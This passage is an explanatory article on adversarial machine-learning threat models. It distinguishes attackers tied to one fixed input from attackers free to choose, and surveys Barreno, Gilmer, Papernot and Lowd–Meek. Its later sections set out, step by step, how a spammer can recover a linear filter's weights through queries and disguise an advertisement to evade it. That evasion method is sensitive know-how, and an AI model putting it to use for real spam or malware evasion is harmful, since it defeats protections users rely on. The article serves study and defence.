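# Fixed starting inputs and attacker-chosen inputs in adversarial threat models

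## An attacker with one required input and an attacker free to choose

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learned programs fail and how designers can prevent it. Much of the field deals with classifiers, which take an input, such as an email or a photograph, and give it one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is a classifier with two labels, "spam" and "legitimate", which it learns to apply from messages that people have already sorted.

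Two spammers facing the same filter can have different needs. The first has a contract to deliver one particular advertisement for watches. She may misspell words, swap in synonyms or rearrange sentences, but the text that reaches the inbox still has to sell those watches. She succeeds if the filter labels some version of that advertisement legitimate, and fails if it blocks every version, however much other spam it lets through. The second spammer works for dozens of sellers and earns the same from each. He succeeds as soon as any message from any campaign gets through, and if the filter blocks a campaign completely, he loses only the time he spent on it.

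The filter gives each message x a label f(x). The first spammer's *starting input*, x₀, is the watch advertisement before she changes anything. The *allowed changes* are the alterations she may make, and A(x₀) is the set of all versions she can reach with them. She needs an x in A(x₀) with f(x) = legitimate, while the second spammer can look for such an x among all the spam he could send. If the watch advertisement is among his campaigns, any message that works for her would also work for him, but a message that works for him may not be in A(x₀). To stop her, the filter has to label the versions of one message correctly, but to stop him it has to label all of his spam correctly.

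A spammer whose purpose requires one particular advertisement has a *fixed starting input*, which she cannot exchange for another. A spammer who can select or build his own message has an *attacker-chosen input*. His message still needs a *payload*, the content that makes an input useful to the attacker. A soup recipe would pass the spam filter but earn him nothing. For a spammer the payload is an advertisement, and for someone attacking a virus scanner it is malicious code that still runs.

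### Terms for describing an attack

A classifier makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to cause them. Its *natural error rate*, r, is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that it labels wrongly. At r = 1%, it mislabels one ordinary test message in a hundred. These mistakes help the first spammer only if her advertisement happens to be among them, but the second spammer can search for them, a method called a *test set attack*.

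An *adversarial example* is, broadly, an input designed to make a machine-learning system make a mistake. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also gives the narrower definition that most work on defences uses. It starts from a natural input x, such as a photograph from a test set, and a mathematical distance D between inputs. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε. The number ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel, so ε limits how much each pixel's value may change. The definition assumes that a small enough change leaves the true label the same, as when a photograph of a cat is slightly speckled but still shows a cat.

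Many papers, but not all, also require that the classifier labelled the original x correctly, a detail that matters for the two spammers. Without that requirement, an ordinary photograph that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an adversarial example at distance zero, even though the attacker has done nothing. The budget ε also has no meaning if an attacker writes a message from scratch, because there is no original to measure from. Some attackers who do have a starting input don't need to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the altered program has to keep its malicious behaviour but may otherwise change a great deal.

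A *threat model* states which attacker a defence should withstand, usually in terms of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, since a claim of security that names no attacker is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They also expect attackers to stay within it. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to a certain size under one distance measure, an attack that uses another may be useful research, but it does not break the defence. The same rule applies to the choice of input. If the second spammer gets an advertisement for pills past a filter, that disproves a claim that the filter stops all spam, but not a claim limited to the watch advertisement.

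The two standard cases for an attacker's knowledge are full knowledge and query access. An attacker with full knowledge (a "white-box" attacker) has the model and its parameters, and can compute how each change to an input will move the output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, defines query access, which gives the attacker much less, as the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. An attacker with only query access, or less, is a "black-box" attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, adds that even this attacker knows something, because anyone who attacks a malware detector knows what it is for and roughly what data it was trained on. A model that is robust against attackers with full knowledge is also robust against attackers with query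 access, but the converse doesn't hold. An attacker's knowledge doesn't determine which input the attacker needs, since either spammer could have a copy of the filter or be limited to sending mail and watching what arrives.

Some classifiers can also *abstain*, that is, decline to give a label. SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter that researchers have often attacked, scores each message and compares the score with two thresholds. The three possible results are spam, unsure and ham, the trade's word for legitimate mail (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011). Whether "unsure" defeats a spammer depends on what happens to the message next. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) groups unsure messages with legitimate ones for practical purposes, because the user will see both and will never see the spam. On that reading, a spammer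 whose message is labelled "unsure" has succeeded. If the mail program held unsure messages back for inspection, the spammer would have failed.

### The Specificity axis

The distinction between the two spammers is an old one in this field. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. Influence separates attackers who tamper with the training data ("causative") from those who only exploit the trained classifier ("exploratory"). Security violation separates attacks that get harmful inputs accepted ("integrity") from attacks that cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable ("availability"). Specificity concerns which inputs the attacker cares about, and ranges from "targeted" attacks, which focus on a particular input or a small set of them, to "indiscriminate" attacks, which have a looser goal such as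 "any false negative", meaning any harmful input that the classifier accepts as harmless.

Barreno and colleagues' running example in 2006 was a system that watches network traffic for intrusions. In an exploratory attack, a targeted attacker searches a small set of possible intrusions for one that the system permits, while an indiscriminate attacker looks for any permitted intrusion. Their longer 2010 article describes a "shifty spammer" who disguises spam by altering headers or replacing typical spam words with rarer synonyms. In the Targeted version he has a particular spam to get past the filter, but in the Indiscriminate version he has no preference and can modify several campaigns to see which evades it.

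The article also describes constraints on the spammer. Both versions need a way to learn whether a message arrived. Both lose sales if they disguise the text so heavily that readers no longer understand or trust it, which limits the changes worth making. The Indiscriminate spammer's freedom brings another risk, because he sends many trial messages and their number may look anomalous and give him away.

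The axis also applies to attacks on training. In a scenario called "the spam foretold", the attacker sends harmless mail that contains the words of a coming advertisement in a different order. A filter that counts single words cannot distinguish the two, so after its owner retrains it on the harmless mail, it may accept the advertisement too. The attack is Targeted if the attacker has already chosen the advertisement, and Indiscriminate if he has many possible variants of a spam message and needs only one to pass.

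"Indiscriminate" covers two different goals. The spammer with many variants needs the filter to fail only once, on any of them. In the "rogue filter" scenario, the attacker wants the filter to block a significant portion of all legitimate mail, so a single blocked message would be no use to him. Both are called Indiscriminate because neither has a required input, but the second attacker has to damage the classifier broadly. Only the spammer is free to choose in the sense meant here, because any single failure is enough for him.

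Barreno and colleagues called the axis a continuous spectrum in 2006, and in 2010 they wrote that every axis of their taxonomy is a spectrum, especially Specificity. For example, a spammer with five acceptable advertisements is close to the first spammer, while one who must sell watches but may write any text he likes is much closer to the second. Later work divides this range into five classes of constraint on the attacker.

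As early as 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested different defences depending on where an attack fell on the axis. They reasoned that an attacker who depends on the label of one input is sensitive to small movements of the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a classifier accepts from those it rejects. Randomizing the boundary slightly may make the classifier reject the input the attacker needs. An attacker who can use any accepted input loses little when the boundary shifts. Their table of defences therefore lists randomization against targeted exploratory attacks on integrity but not against indiscriminate ones. They presented these defences as speculative and noted that randomization also raises the classifier's ordinary error rate.

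### Two meanings of "targeted"

For some years "targeted" kept the meaning that Barreno and colleagues had given it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a 2014 journal article by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, illustrates the word with a specific spam email that the filter takes for legitimate. There was no need to specify which wrong label the attacker wanted, because a spam filter can give an email only one wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that with any two-class classifier, lowering the probability of the correct label is the same as raising the probability of the other.

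Image classifiers can have many labels, so an attacker may care which wrong label the network assigns. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) distinguished several goals by the kind of error the attacker wants. In "misclassification", any wrong label will do. In "targeted misclassification", the attacker produces inputs that the network assigns to one chosen class. In "source/target misclassification", the attacker must also start from a specific input, such as a picture of a vehicle that is changed slightly so that the network classifies it as an ostrich. The word "targeted", which had earlier described the input, now described the label. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, also applies "specificity" to the choice of label, under the heading "Adversarial Specificity".

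The two questions are independent, and each combination of answers describes an attack that somebody might want to carry out:

| | Specific wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Specific input | Impersonation: an attacker disguises her own face so that a recognition system takes her for one particular authorised user. | Dodging: the same attacker wants the system to take her for anybody but herself. |
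| Any input | A fooling image: an attacker builds a pattern of noise that a network confidently labels "television". | A critic who wants one documented mistake submits whatever pictures he likes until the classifier mislabels one. |

In the earlier notation, an attacker who must start from a specific input x₀ can choose only from the set A(x₀). An attacker who needs a specific wrong label t must make f(x) equal t, not just make it wrong. An attacker can face either restriction without the other. With only two labels, there is only one possible wrong label, so the columns of the table are equivalent and the two spammers differ only in whether they must start from a specific input.

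Dodging and the fooling image show that the two usages can give the same attack opposite labels. The survey classes dodging as non-targeted, because any other identity will serve. Under Barreno and colleagues' definition it is targeted, because the attacker has only one face and must get it past the system. The fooling image, which Papernot and colleagues take from work by Nguyen and colleagues, is in their terms a targeted misclassification with no source class. But it belongs at the indiscriminate end of the Specificity axis, because its maker needed no particular picture.

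In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) tried to clarify the terminology. They kept "attack specificity" for the choice of input and introduced "error specificity" for the choice of wrong label. An error is "specific" if the attacker wants one particular label and "generic" if any wrong label will do. They observed that attacks of either kind can be targeted or indiscriminate in the older sense. In a footnote, they rejected Papernot and colleagues' usage because it could be confused with the earlier one. Biggio and Roli repeated the distinction and the footnote a year later.

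Carlini and colleagues (2019) report "targeted" as a name for attacks that move examples from a source class to a chosen class. They contrast this with a looser goal, under which "any input being misclassified represents a successful attack". That goal describes the critic in the bottom right cell of the table only if he may also choose the input. An experimenter who draws a photograph from a test set and gives it to the attacker has supplied a *random starting input*. The attacker's goal doesn't require that particular photograph, but he isn't allowed to exchange it for another.

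Both meanings of "targeted" now appear in official terminology. In a standard vocabulary meant to unify earlier work, Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion, an attack on a trained classifier, as changing a sample's label to a class of the attacker's choice. They describe "targeted poisoning" as an attack on the labels of a few targeted samples. A reader who sees the phrase "targeted evasion attack" can therefore often tell which label the attacker wanted, but not whether the attacker needed that particular input or merely started from it.

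## Who picks the starting input and what may be changed

Whether an attacker needs a particular input or merely starts from it depends on who picked that input. How far the attacker may change it is a separate question, but descriptions of attacks often combine the two. For instance, "a small perturbation of a test image" implies both that somebody took the starting input from a test set and that the attacker may change it only slightly. Real attackers can have little choice of input but wide freedom to change it, or the reverse. A pirate who restreams a boxing match has to start from that match, but he can crop it, shrink it or put a wide border around it. A vandal who can choose any road sign in a city may have only one small sticker to put on it.

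The attacker's purpose can determine the starting input, as it does for the pirate, or the input can be set by chance or chosen freely by the attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask whether the attacker chooses the input to be perturbed or receives it as a sample from the data distribution, the source of the classifier's ordinary inputs. In a footnote, they trace this distinction to the two kinds of spammer in Barreno and colleagues. Their question leaves out cases where the attacker's purpose requires one particular input, although some of their own examples are of that kind.

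### The combinations as games

Each combination of answers gives a small game between a defender, who fixes a classifier f, and an attacker, who submits an input x. Let y(x) be the true label of x. For a picture, this is the label a careful person would give, and for a program it follows from what the program does when it runs. Two versions of the set of allowed changes A(x₀) matter most:

- N(x₀) contains the inputs near x₀, either within a perturbation budget ε or so similar that people cannot tell them from x₀.
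- K(x₀) contains all inputs that keep the content of x₀, however different they look.

An attacker who builds an input from scratch has no starting input x₀ and can choose anything in a set C of acceptable inputs, such as all messages that contain an advertisement.

| Starting input and allowed changes | Order of moves | The attacker wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, small change | Purpose sets x₀; defender fixes f; attacker submits x | x is in N(x₀) and f(x) ≠ y(x) |
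| Fixed start, content kept | Purpose sets x₀; defender fixes f; attacker submits x | x is in K(x₀) and f(x) ≠ y(x) |
| Random start, small change | Defender fixes f; chance draws x₀; attacker submits x | x is in N(x₀) and f(x) ≠ y(x) |
| Random start, content kept | Defender fixes f; chance draws x₀; attacker submits x | x is in K(x₀) and f(x) ≠ y(x) |
| Chosen start, small change | Defender fixes f; attacker picks x₀ and submits x | x is in N(x₀) and f(x) ≠ y(x) |
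| Chosen start, content kept | Defender fixes f; attacker picks x₀ and submits x | x is in K(x₀) and f(x) ≠ y(x) |
| No start, input built from scratch | Defender fixes f; attacker submits x | x is in C and f(x) ≠ y(x) |

An attacker who needs a specific wrong label t has to achieve f(x) = t. With a fixed start, the attacker cannot exchange x₀ after learning how f behaves, and it matters little whether x₀ or f came first. A stop sign may have stood at its junction for decades before anybody trained the classifier, while a boxing match may take place long after the platform installed its filter. For a given f, an attacker with a fixed start can win only if A(x₀) contains an error. An attacker with a random start can win on the share of starting inputs whose allowed changes include an error. An attacker who picks the start needs only one such input to exist, but has to find it.

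The starting input x₀, and therefore who picks it, matters only if the rules limit how the attacker can change it. Without a limit, an attacker who is given a photograph of a cat can submit one of a lorry instead.

The winning condition uses the true label of the submitted input, y(x), rather than that of the starting input, y(x₀). Benchmarks with small budgets use y(x₀) because they assume the two are equal. With larger changes, the labels can differ, and scoring with y(x₀) can then miss real errors or count false ones. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images that turn into coloured noise while the classifier keeps its original label at almost full confidence. Scoring with y(x₀) would record no errors on these images, although the object is gone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in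 which robustness on small colour photographs levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. Scoring with y(x₀) counts the classifier as wrong on those images, although they may no longer show what they showed before.

In all seven games the defender commits to f before the attacker submits anything. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this order matters because an attacker who had to choose a method first, without reference to f, would produce inputs of a stable kind, and the defender could collect samples and train on them. Several published detectors of adversarial examples did not state this order, and other researchers later broke many of them. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which each side responds to the other's last move.

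### The random start of most benchmarks

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers that propose defences against small perturbations and found that well over fifty followed the same rules, most of them unstated. Under these rules, the attacker receives an input drawn from the data distribution and may change it by at most ε, measured by an ℓp norm. The ℓp norms combine the changes to individual pixels into one number. The ℓ∞ norm, for example, is the largest change to any single pixel.

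The starting input in these rules is random, neither required by the attacker's goal nor chosen by the attacker. Experimenters use many such inputs to measure average robustness. That average doesn't show whether one particular advertisement or stop sign is safe, and even a high average doesn't rule out the single failure needed by an attacker who is free to choose the starting input.

When the starting input is random, the attacker also wins without changing anything if the classifier already gets that input wrong, unless the rules exclude such inputs. Zimmerli and colleagues exclude them when counting successful attacks, and *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) excludes them in a definition. This makes sense for an experiment on the effect of a change, but it leaves out wins that would count for an attacker who wants an error and doesn't care how it happens.

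### The five classes of Gilmer and colleagues

Gilmer and colleagues divide attackers into five classes according to what they may submit.

1. *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a draw from the data distribution and may make only changes that a person comparing the two versions could not detect.
2. *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker again receives a draw, but may change it in any way that keeps the content. A picture of a particular person must clearly still show that person.
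3. *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may produce any input that would look or sound real to a person.
4. *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may produce any input that carries a payload. It might have to be a picture of a cat, but not of a particular cat.
5. *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may produce anything.

In terms of the games, the first two classes have a random start, with N(x₀) and K(x₀) as the allowed changes. The other three have no required start and differ only in C, which contains plausible inputs, inputs with a payload, or all inputs. The five classes can't be ranked from strictest to loosest, because malware can carry a payload and still look highly suspicious, while a harmless voicemail can sound real without carrying one. Some attackers need an input that is plausible and also carries a payload. In one of the paper's examples, a television advertisement hides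 a command that makes a voice assistant unlock a security system, and a person listening in the room must not notice.

Two of the combinations have no class of their own. The first is a fixed start, because both perturbation classes are defined as beginning with a random draw. Yet the paper's main example of content preservation is the pirated boxing match, which is determined by the pirate's business rather than drawn at random. It is more useful to apply "content-preserving" only to the allowed changes and to state separately who picked the start. The second is a chosen start with a small change, for example when an attacker searches a test set for a photograph that a tiny alteration will move across the decision boundary. Gilmer and colleagues recognise this option, remarking that an attacker who fails with one starting input may succeed with another.

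"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no real system for which an attacker needed an indistinguishable perturbation, and considered the examples in earlier papers unconvincing. One was a number plate altered so subtly that traffic cameras misread it but police officers notice nothing. A driver would do better with a clear spray that makes photographs of the plate unreadable, because it also works when people review the pictures. Another was a cheque that a machine reads as a larger sum. The bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller saw that the cheque and the amount disagreed. In many cases, being harder to notice helps an attacker but isn't necessary.

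In work on images, the word "unrestricted" usually refers only to the size of the change, though it sounds like the fifth class. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) explains that unrestricted examples need not stay within a geometric distance of the original image but must keep its meaning. The formal definition by Fazlija and colleagues requires a reference image that the classifier labelled correctly, and for simplicity leaves out attacks that generate an image from scratch. An "unrestricted" attacker in this sense still has to keep the content of a starting image, which he may not have chosen.

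### Cases near the borders

An attacker who wants cars to crash at one particular junction has a fixed starting input, the stop sign there. An attacker who will accept a crash anywhere can look for a faded or half-hidden sign that cars already recognise poorly. Gilmer and colleagues consider both attackers and call the one with a choice of signs the worst case. Both can use obvious changes such as stickers, scratches and other defacement. If human drivers must still recognise the altered sign, the attack on the one junction is content-preserving. It is doubtful whether that label still applies if the attacker puts a bag over the sign or knocks it down. A camera output of "no stop sign" is then correct, so the attacker causes a crash without any misclassified input, meaning an x for which f(x) ≠ y(x). Gilmer and colleagues treat this as evidence that the game may leave out what matters for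 the system's security. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker, because signs also blow over in the wind.

The pirate with the boxing match fits the game with a fixed start and preserved content much better. A program on the streaming platform checks whether his stream matches the copyrighted broadcast, and he needs a version that it fails to match. His viewers want him to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates have cropped the picture or filmed a television screen. If the pirate were willing to stream whichever of this month's paid events got through, he could choose his starting input. Gilmer and colleagues describe two social media attacks that differ in the same way. A person who posts compromising images to harass somebody needs images of that victim, while a troll who wants any objectionable picture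 to appear can try one after another.

Malware is harder to classify. Gilmer and colleagues call it content-constrained, because its author controls the whole program and can submit anything that runs and delivers the payload. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, a personal essay about their paper, calls the same attack "functional content preservation", which suggests an existing program whose function must be preserved. Both descriptions can be accurate, for different attackers. A criminal who bought one finished program and cannot write another has a fixed starting input, even if he can repackage the code extensively. A skilled author who needs some program that steals passwords can start over with a different design. The dispute is over how much of the original program counts as the payload. If the payload means everything the program does, the acceptable inputs are exactly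 the versions of that program, and K(x₀) and C are the same set.

Gilmer and colleagues also criticise two defence papers that let the malware author alter only a few of the features a detector extracts from a program. Malware authors care about those features only when doing so helps them, and they already write viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the decryption code.

Every member of the banned group has their face in a database of people who may not enter a certain area, and the group succeeds if any one of them gets in. Cameras look for matches, while guards who don't know the faces check that visitors keep their faces visible and behave normally. Gilmer and colleagues class this as a non-suspicious input because the group can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. They argue that the undisguised face is hardly a starting input if the defender never sees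 it before the disguise goes on.

That argument works for a good mask, which can turn any member into almost anybody. It is weaker if the group has only spectacles and make-up, because each member can then take on only faces that resemble their own. The group then has one starting input per member, while a banned person acting alone has a single fixed one. This lets the group send whichever member the cameras recognise worst, although a member whom the guards stop may not get a second try. Without guards, nobody has to look plausible, so the attack becomes unconstrained.

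A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can also hold anything in front of the camera, and Gilmer and colleagues call this case unconstrained too. The attack has no fixed starting input. The phone determines the classifier and its owner determines the label the thief needs, but neither determines what the thief shows the camera. The thief does have to make a physical object, which Gilmer and colleagues treat as a separate limit that can apply in any class.

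In image spam, the spammer puts the advertisement in a picture composed to evade the filter. There is no original picture, so a defence that keeps the labels of ordinary photographs stable under small changes has no obvious bearing on the attack. The input is clearly attacker-chosen as long as the spammer can decide what to advertise and how. If a client insists on an exact text, the spammer must keep that text but can still choose the picture around it, which makes the case closer to that of a spammer who has to deliver a single watch advertisement.

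### When a payload leaves a free choice

Malware and image spam both show that "must carry a payload" can describe very different attackers. One way to compare them is to treat the payload requirement as a list of acceptable starting inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₖ, together with everything that keeps the content of one of them:

C = K(x₁) ∪ K(x₂) ∪ … ∪ K(xₖ)

The symbol ∪ joins the sets into one. The number of starting inputs, k, is 1 for the pirate who must show one boxing match, 6 for a banned group of six with simple disguises, and possibly thousands for an attacker who accepts any stop sign in a city. Nobody could list every starting input for a spammer who may write any text that sells watches.

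If the defender makes the classifier correct on every version of x₁, an attacker who must start from x₁ has lost. The payload is loose enough to count as free choice only if the attacker can easily switch to another starting input, x₂. How hard it is to switch matters as much as how many starting inputs are available. A malware author who needs a year to write a second program is in practice tied to the first. The starting inputs also have to differ in ways that affect the classifier, because five advertisements with nearly the same wording may all fail together.

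By this test, a payload such as "a picture of a cat" gives the attacker almost complete freedom to choose the starting picture, while "a picture of this cat" gives no choice. Neither phrase limits how much the attacker may change the picture.

### Large changes to a given start

Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defence against small changes protects against large changes that preserve an image's content. They used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, as a stand-in for the case of an attacker who has to get a picture of a particular person past a filter. The altered image had to remain clearly recognisable as the same digit. The defence, by Madry and colleagues, was then the leading one on MNIST. It used *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered as harmfully as possible within a set limit. The limit for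 each pixel was a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many attempts to break the defence within that limit had failed.

Their first attack changed only the background. They counted every pixel with a value above 0.7 as part of the digit, along with all pixels within two horizontal or vertical steps of one, and let the attack set the remaining pixels to any value. The defence was 0% robust to this attack. The second attack drew a line across the image at a random place and angle, and tried another line if the label stayed correct. It used no knowledge of the network's weights, architecture or training data, and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error.

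These 2018 results do not contradict Madry and colleagues' claim, which covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail. Raising the budget would not have helped, because the altered images were so far from the originals in any ℓp norm that a budget large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. The starting inputs came from a dataset, so no attacker needed any of them. But because robustness was 0%, an attacker who needed one particular digit would have succeeded with it.

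The norms are also a poor measure of subtle changes. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person, but for most images it is a large one in any ℓp norm. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggested testing defences on whole families of content-preserving changes that the designers had kept out of training.

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) followed this approach with 15 changes to the MNIST test images, including blurring, rotation, fog and zigzag lines. They checked by eye that the digits stayed readable. They did not optimise the changes against any network, so the results show average rather than worst-case behaviour. An ordinary network averaged 91.21% accuracy, while one defended with Madry and colleagues' training method averaged 80.06%. When the only change was to make the images brighter, the ordinary network scored 97.32% and the defended one 44.64%.

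They attribute the loss to a trick that earlier researchers had found in the defended network. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the network can treat everything below about 0.5 as black and everything above it as white. Changing one of these pixels by the permitted 0.3 then leaves it on the same side of the threshold. This blocks the permitted attack almost completely, but doesn't protect against changes that move pixels across the threshold. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found severe drops on MNIST-C after adversarial training, and no significant gain in robustness.

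Results on other images are less one-sided. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training improved the overall score on an older benchmark of photographs, also with 15 kinds of corruption. Mu and Gilmer knew that such training helps on photographs and were not surprised by the contrast, given the thresholding trick on MNIST. The sharp losses on MNIST are therefore poor evidence that training against small changes generally makes a classifier worse at handling large ones.

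Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on photographs altered by artificial fog, snow, warping and other changes that an attack optimises against the network. They scored each defence relative to the accuracy that training against the same attack could achieve, which counts as 100. Averaged over six attacks that the defences had not trained on, an ordinary network scored 14.0. Training against small ℓ∞ changes gave some protection against these attacks, raising the average to 42.3 with a budget of 4. Increasing the budget to 32 lowered the average to 31.8, even though the score against ℓ∞ attacks themselves rose from 72.1 to 88.1.

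Training directly on content-preserving changes has a similar limit. When Mu and Gilmer trained a network on all but one of 31 changes, its average accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, although training on that change would have almost solved it. Zimmerli and colleagues found in 2025 that a network trained on images covered by geometric masks could handle masks of new shapes and sizes, but not new colours.

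People cope with such masks much better than classifiers do. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) studied them as a way to improve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Visible masks reduced the accuracy of every model they tested by more than 50 percentage points. In the later experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength. Under the strongest mask, the best of five models missed about 13% of the images that people got right. They also tested 36 models with a wider set of changes, and larger models generally did better. None of these changes adapted to the model under attack, so an attacker who could optimise them might do more damage.

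An attacker who does not keep changes small may be noticed. Fazlija and colleagues ran six "unrestricted" attacks against a network trained to resist small ℓ∞ changes, and asked 346 people to rate pictures from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". For all six attacks, the altered pictures did not pass the test for being as convincing as unaltered ones. The participants saw each picture without the original beside it, so the study tested whether the pictures looked suspicious, not whether people could tell two versions apart. The result would matter to the banned group trying to get past a guarded door, but not to the person pirating the boxing match.

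*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) examines whether teachers can protect exercises against cheating with AI by altering the pictures in them, so the person who alters the image has a legitimate purpose. Each exercise is a fixed starting input because students still have to answer that question. The altered images had an average similarity to the originals of 0.580, on a scale where identical images score 1. People who compared the two versions and reached a decision still judged in 97.8% of cases that both contained the same answerable content.

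## Attacking and defending one required input

An attacker with a fixed starting input has to change it until the classifier gets it wrong, and each change makes the input less useful to the attacker. The spammer with the watch advertisement loses some sales with every word she disguises, so she wants the version that loses the fewest sales and still gets past the filter. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) was the first paper to state this search as a mathematical problem.

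They describe each input by n numbers, its *features*, such as whether a message contains a certain word. The attacker has an ideal instance x₀, for example the email that makes the best sales pitch, and a cost function that measures how far any other input x falls short of it:

cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − x₀₁| + c₂|x₂ − x₀₂| + … + cₙ|xₙ − x₀ₙ|

Here xᵢ is feature i of the input, x₀ᵢ is the same feature of the ideal instance, and cᵢ is the price of changing it by one unit. The product's name would have a higher price than most other words in an advertisement. If every price is 1, the cost is simply the number of words the spammer has added or disguised. The *minimal adversarial cost*, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any input that the filter accepts:

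MAC = min { cost(x) : f(x) = legitimate }

The MAC is the distance from x₀ to the nearest point across the decision boundary, measured by the attacker's cost function. If she accepts a cost of at most B, her allowed changes A(x₀) are all inputs x with cost(x) ≤ B, and she can win only if the MAC is at most B. To protect x₀, a defender has to keep the boundary more than B away from it.

Adding up the penalties for separate changes is a simplification. If a spammer replaces "watch" with "timepiece", the formula includes one penalty for removing a word and another for adding one, although the message means almost the same to her readers.

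Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker can submit inputs and see their labels, and already has one blocked input and one accepted input. They point out that if the attacker had no preference among inputs, she would need no queries, because the accepted input would be as good as any other. A spammer who is free to choose his message is close to this position once he has any accepted message that contains an advertisement. An attacker with a fixed starting input can be much worse off. For example, if a classifier accepts only two inputs and the attacker knows the one she prefers less, she can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the number of features.

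### A linear spam filter

Most spam filters are easier to search than that. A *linear* classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For example, a filter might block every message that scores 0 or more. The required advertisement scores 4.0, and the spammer can add harmless words that each subtract 0.5. Eight words bring the score to 0, which the filter still blocks, so she needs nine. Another spammer can send any of four other drafts instead.

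| Message | Score | Harmless words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Required advertisement | 4.0 | 9 |
| Draft A | 2.5 | 6 |
| Draft B | 1.0 | 3 |
| Draft C | 0.4 | 1 |
| Draft D | −0.2 | 0 |

The spammer who is free to choose a draft sends draft D unchanged. If the filter's designer made each harmless word subtract only 0.25, the required advertisement would need 17 harmless words instead of nine, but draft D would still pass.

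### Learning the weights by sending queries

The spammer usually doesn't know the weights. For linear classifiers whose features can take any value, such as a length or a frequency, Lowd and Meek give an algorithm that finds a nearly cheapest input from the labels alone:

1. Start from the blocked input and change its features, one at a time, to their values in the accepted input. At some point the label flips, so the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero. This takes at most n queries.
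2. Call the size of that weight 1. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label as it was, so the attacker can choose the unit.
3. Use binary search on that feature, halving the interval each time, to find an accepted input almost on the boundary. Then move the feature one unit away from the boundary. The resulting input is still accepted, and its score is about 1 below the threshold.
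4. From there, change one other feature until the label flips. If this takes 2 units, the feature's weight is about ½, because 2 × ½ makes up the missing 1. If even a very large change in either direction has no effect, treat the weight as zero. Repeat for every feature.
5. Divide the size of each weight by the price of its feature, and pick the feature with the highest ratio. Starting from x₀, change only that feature until the filter accepts the input.

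Changing one feature is enough because the score and the cost are both sums over features. Changing the best feature always moves the score by the same amount per unit of cost, and no mixture of features moves it more. The attacker can come within any chosen percentage of the MAC using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with n.

The algorithm doesn't work if each word is either present or absent, because the spammer cannot measure a word's weight by adding more of it. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The spammer can still find an accepted message close to her ideal one without this knowledge. She starts from an accepted message and works back towards the ideal one, undoing each unnecessary change and replacing two changes with a different one wherever the message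 still passes. When no such step is left, and all changes count equally, her message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a version with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would lower the score by more than two of hers combined, and she would already have made that swap.

They tested this method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had sorted by hand. When the attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against the first filter and 10 against the second. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed over 50% more. The median attack took 261,000 queries against the first filter and 119,000 against the second. Using a list of 1,000 common words instead reduced the queries to 25,000 and 10,000, but increased the word changes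 to 34 and 12.

These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker found no word that affected the label (16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other). Each query represents an email sent to a test account, so the attack requires a lot of traffic for one advertisement. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and note that an attacker who knows something about spam filters could use far fewer queries.

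### Evasion without reconstructing the classifier

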